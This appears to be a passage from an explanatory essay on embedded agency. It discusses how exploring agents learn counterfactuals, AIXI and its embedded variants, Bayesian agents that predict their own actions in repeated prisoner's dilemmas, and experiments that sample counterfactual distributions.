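An agent that usually takes one box will find by exploring that taking both pays $1,000 more. If it then makes a habit of taking both, it will get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Further exploration won't lead it back, because taking one box on a random occasion now pays nothing.

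In both cases exploration works like a causal intervention. A random device replaces the agent's usual reasons for acting, while everyone else's expectations of the agent stay the same. The records are accurate, but they show what happens if an honest guard steals once. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent has no guarantee of realistic counterfactuals if it doesn't learn from exploration, and will still get some wrong if it does. These errors seem to arise when another part of the environment, such as a good model of the agent, behaves like the agent.

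### When there is no second try

Exploration also works only if the agent survives its experiments. Suppose that in a second room, turning right sends the robot down a shaft and destroys it. The robot can't find this out by turning right and then use what it learned. If it turns right at random on 1% of days, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year.

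If the robot can't tell the two rooms apart beforehand, no policy is safe in both. A robot that never turns right loses $5 a day in the room with the $10 note, while one that is sure to turn right eventually will be destroyed in the room with the shaft. As long as the robot keeps turning left, it will see the same things in both rooms, so its willingness to experiment has to depend on how likely it thought a shaft was at the start. People can often learn about such dangers by watching others or by testing a cheap copy, but these methods require something similar enough to the agent and its situation.

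Even when an action seems reversible, the agent that tries again has changed slightly. The essay *You Only Get One Shot* proposes thinking about embedded agency in terms of "actor-moments", each of which gets one chance to do something and then becomes part of the history of the world. In this picture, what we call an agent is a series of similar actor-moments. Updating one's memory is then a special case of modifying oneself, which is a special case of building a successor.

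The robot that turns right on Monday therefore can't use what it learns. It can only leave a record for Tuesday's robot, and there may be no robot on Tuesday. The essay suggests that we find this way of thinking unnatural because most of the actors we meet have been selected for durability. They change so little from one action to the next that treating them as lasting agents, separate from their surroundings, is usually accurate enough. The essay adds that future agents, especially artificial ones, may depart from this pattern more easily.

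A reader thought the picture fit myopia, a lack of concern for the future, better. But an actor-moment can care about what happens after it acts. The reply was that a myopic actor-moment would at least have to be indifferent to whether similar ones came later. The essay presents the picture as an aid to intuition and does not address what counts as an act, how long a moment lasts or how to understand counterfactuals.

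### How AIXI learns from outside the world

AIXI, the ideal learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans its experiments as well as its other actions. At each step k, it sends an action aₖ to its environment and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this continues until step m. It considers every program q that could be producing the observations and rewards. A program of ℓ(q) bits has a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI chooses

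aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) W.

Each "max" ranges over the actions available at a step, and the Σ after it ranges over the observations and rewards that might follow. W is the total weight of all programs that would produce the whole sequence of observations and rewards if AIXI took the whole sequence of actions:

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program. AIXI considers every possible future, assumes it will also choose well at later steps, and weights each future by the programs that would produce it.

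Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen of the room. In both, the left-hand note is worth $5. The right-hand note is worthless in the first program, which is 10 bits long, and worth $10 in the second, which is 12 bits long. The shorter program has four times the weight of the other, so AIXI assigns a 20% probability to finding $10 on the right. This puts AIXI in the same position as the robot in the earlier calculation, so it will try the right if more than three days remain after today. A different programming language could change the programs' lengths enough that AIXI would never try the right.

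In the second formula, the program q takes the actions as input. Every program therefore assigns consequences to every action, including those AIXI never takes, and none needs to include an account of why AIXI acts as it does. Each program thus supplies the missing function f from actions to values, and AIXI is uncertain only about which function is the right one. AIXI is also far larger than its environments, in the sense that each environment is computable and AIXI is not. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains another AIXI.

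This matters less for prediction than for action. A Bayesian predictor that starts by giving some hypothesis a probability of 1/1,024 will never do worse than that hypothesis by more than 10 bits in total, even if all its hypotheses are false. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known guarantees for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. They object that AIXI explains rational action only by making the agent much bigger than its world. They don't object to its impracticality, since a theory can be illuminating even if nobody can run it.

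Simply adding agents like AIXI to the list of hypotheses creates a circular problem. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses, agent 1's best policy may change. Agent 2 must then add this new policy, which may change agent 2's best policy, and so on. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues solved this problem with "reflective oracles", idealised devices that answer questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can treat others like itself as part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, though the agent still has unlimited computing power.

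Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model measures an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a super-intelligent designer outside the world who chooses which agent to put into it.

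### Predicting actions along with everything else

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions instead of treating them as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study this version, called joint AIXI. The agent's history is a single sequence in which actions alternate with percepts (observations together with rewards), and a universal predictor forecasts the whole sequence. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on it, which gives more weight to hypotheses under which that action was likely. Joint AIXI therefore reasons much as evidential decision theory prescribes.

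People had often assumed that this approach fails, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it. They prove that it can fail in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and each percept just copies the action. A person would quickly notice the pattern. Yet for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole series of correct percepts tends to zero. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence. AIXI's original predictor doesn't have this problem. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the correct percepts never falls below a fixed positive number.

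The failure depends on an adversary choosing a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own behaviour isn't computable either, so the agent's hypotheses don't include it and few guarantees cover it. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence that causes the failure.

The other condition is that the predictor's probabilities don't add up to 1. A universal predictor of this kind reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. For example, it might give 0.6 to the next bit being 0, 0.1 to its being 1 and 0.3 to there being no next bit. Normalising means dividing by 0.7, which changes the first two probabilities to about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment among its hypotheses, whoever chooses the actions, as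 long as the interaction never ends. The probability it gives to the correct next percept tends to 1. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments with chance, and they think it unlikely.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention an alternative mixture, in which the agent turns each hypothesis into an environment that responds to actions before averaging over them. Actions then no longer change the weights directly, and the mixture predicts percepts at least as well as AIXI's original predictor, up to a constant factor. They call it "rather fascinating" because it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential decision theory.

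### Agents that include themselves in the universe

Meulemans and colleagues use joint prediction for a different purpose, to study how agents learn about one another. They contrast two kinds of Bayesian agent. A decoupled agent has beliefs about environments, which respond to its actions, and updates those beliefs only on its percepts. An embedded agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its percepts. It updates on both, so it can learn about the rest of the world from its own actions.

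To choose, an embedded agent has to get an answer for each action out of beliefs that already include a prediction of what it will do. Let ρ be its average prediction over all the universes, weighted by how probable it thinks they are. The agent replaces ρ's prediction of its actions with a policy π that it wants to evaluate, and keeps the predictions of percepts:

ρ^π(history) = the product over all steps t of π(aₜ | past) × ρ(eₜ | past, aₜ),

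where eₜ is the percept that follows action aₜ. The embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward under ρ^π. This is conditioning and not intervention, because ρ(eₜ | past, aₜ) takes account of what the action reveals about the universe. Meulemans and colleagues chose conditioning partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible. It also matches current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

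Conditioning brings back the problem of dividing by zero. One solution is to require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every possible history a positive probability. This is easy to arrange, because only one of the universes has to be completely random.

The requirement ensures that an untaken action has a defined value, but that value may still be badly wrong. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that it is in a universe where it always turns left, and assigns the other 0.1% to a universe where its turns and rewards are both random. A right turn is impossible in the first universe, so when the robot conditions on turning right, it puts all the weight on the random universe. It then values the right turn at the average random reward, regardless of which note is on the right.

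If ρ initially gives some probability to the true universe, which includes the agent's own way of choosing, its predictions converge with probability 1 to those of the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium" in infinitely repeated games where players see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. In this equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

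In their example, two copies of an agent repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents don't know that they are copies. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from a common pool. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability of facing a copy exceeds 1/2.

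At first α may be too low, in which case both defect. But matching moves are evidence that the other is a copy. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ),

where mₖ is the share of the pool that would have defected in all k rounds. Suppose α is 0.2 and mₖ halves in each of the first three rounds. The probability rises from 0.2 to 0.33, then 0.5, then 0.67, so the agents defect three times and cooperate from then on.

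Neither agent cooperates before the fourth round, but by then each has learned enough from defecting to expect the other to match its cooperation. An agent can therefore learn about an untried action if its hypotheses connect that action with ones it has tried. What it learns depends on those hypotheses. If half the pool always defects, mₖ never falls below 0.5, and the probability of a copy never rises above 1/3. The agents then defect forever, and their observations fit their beliefs just as well.

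Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high α is reasonable because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They define the degree of functional similarity between an agent's policy π and its environment ν as

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))],

where w is the agent's prior probability. For example, suppose there are two equally likely policies and the agent is sure that its opponent shares its own. Each matching pair then has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the two were independent, so the similarity is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. This is also how an embedded agent differs from Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant that predicts its own policy but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment.

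In the long run, an agent can become certain that it will cooperate, so the probability it gives to defecting tends to zero. Meulemans and colleagues then define the value of defecting as the limit of its values under a series of less certain beliefs. If each belief gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, defecting has a value of 1 however small ε becomes, and cooperation is the best response. The beliefs could instead give probability ε to the case where only the agent itself defects. They would still tend to certain mutual cooperation, but defecting would have a value of 3. Nothing the agents do or observe favours one series over the other.

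Meulemans and colleagues introduce a shared probability distribution to get a standard that doesn't depend on each agent's private beliefs. The distribution covers the universes allowed by the relations between the agents, such as kinship or a designer's decision to make them play against themselves. All the agents use this distribution to evaluate actions that have zero probability in the true universe. This gives them definite counterfactuals, but the distribution comes from outside their experience.

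### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

Experimenters who can observe many similar cases can learn more. In *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, Raghavan and Bareinboim show that experiments can give direct access to some counterfactual distributions, which belong to the highest of Pearl's three levels. The usual view is that observation and experiment give direct access only to the lower two levels, and that counterfactuals have to come from assumptions. Raghavan and Bareinboim call a distribution realisable if some sequence of physical actions would draw samples from it. Their basic assumption is that a unit, such as a patient or one round on a slot machine, can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who takes a drug, recovers and takes it again counts as a new unit, because they may have developed a tolerance.

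Their main example is a company's AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. The government's auditors worry that the system penalises certain car colours. Colour could also affect tickets indirectly, by changing how fast people drive. The auditors want to know how often drivers of blue cars would get a ticket if the system saw a red car but they drove just as they do in a blue one. They edit the footage so that the system sees a red car, while the driver still has a blue one and drives at the same speed. Giving people red cars wouldn't answer the question, because it might change how they drive. Each edited video is a real sample of what would happen under this mixed condition, assuming the system detects colour only through the pixels the auditors change.

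Another method is to record what someone was about to do before randomising what they do. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a drug court where a judge assigns offenders to counselling or peer support. Following the judge keeps 35% of offenders from reoffending within three months, while either treatment achieves 60% in a randomised trial. The judge chooses well for high-risk offenders but badly for low-risk ones, so an agent that records the judge's intended choice, follows it for high-risk offenders and reverses it for low-risk ones reaches 75%.

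The note-reading robot could use the same method. The $10 is on the left 80% of the time, so forcing the robot to turn right earns an average of $6. But if an engineer also records which way it was about to turn, the records will show that a right turn earns $5 whenever the robot was about to turn left. This wouldn't help the security guard, whose records already show what happens when someone who was going to be honest steals. To find out what happens to habitual thieves, an experimenter would have to change the programs of some applicants before their interviews.

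Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that decides which distributions are realisable. Even an experimenter who could make every possible intervention can't sample a distribution that requires the same variable to arise under two different conditions in one unit, so they can't sample the joint distribution of a unit's outcomes under two different actions. This is why no number of single turns could distinguish the model in which Emmy has slippery hands from the one with separate hazards on each side.

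The other limit is that a realisable distribution describes a population, and estimating it takes many units. A robot that visits the room every day can treat the days as units, provided they are similar enough and the robot doesn't change too much between them. If Emmy faces her choice only once, the turn she takes is a single sample from a single distribution. Anything she believes about the other turn has to come from other cases and her judgement that they resemble her own.
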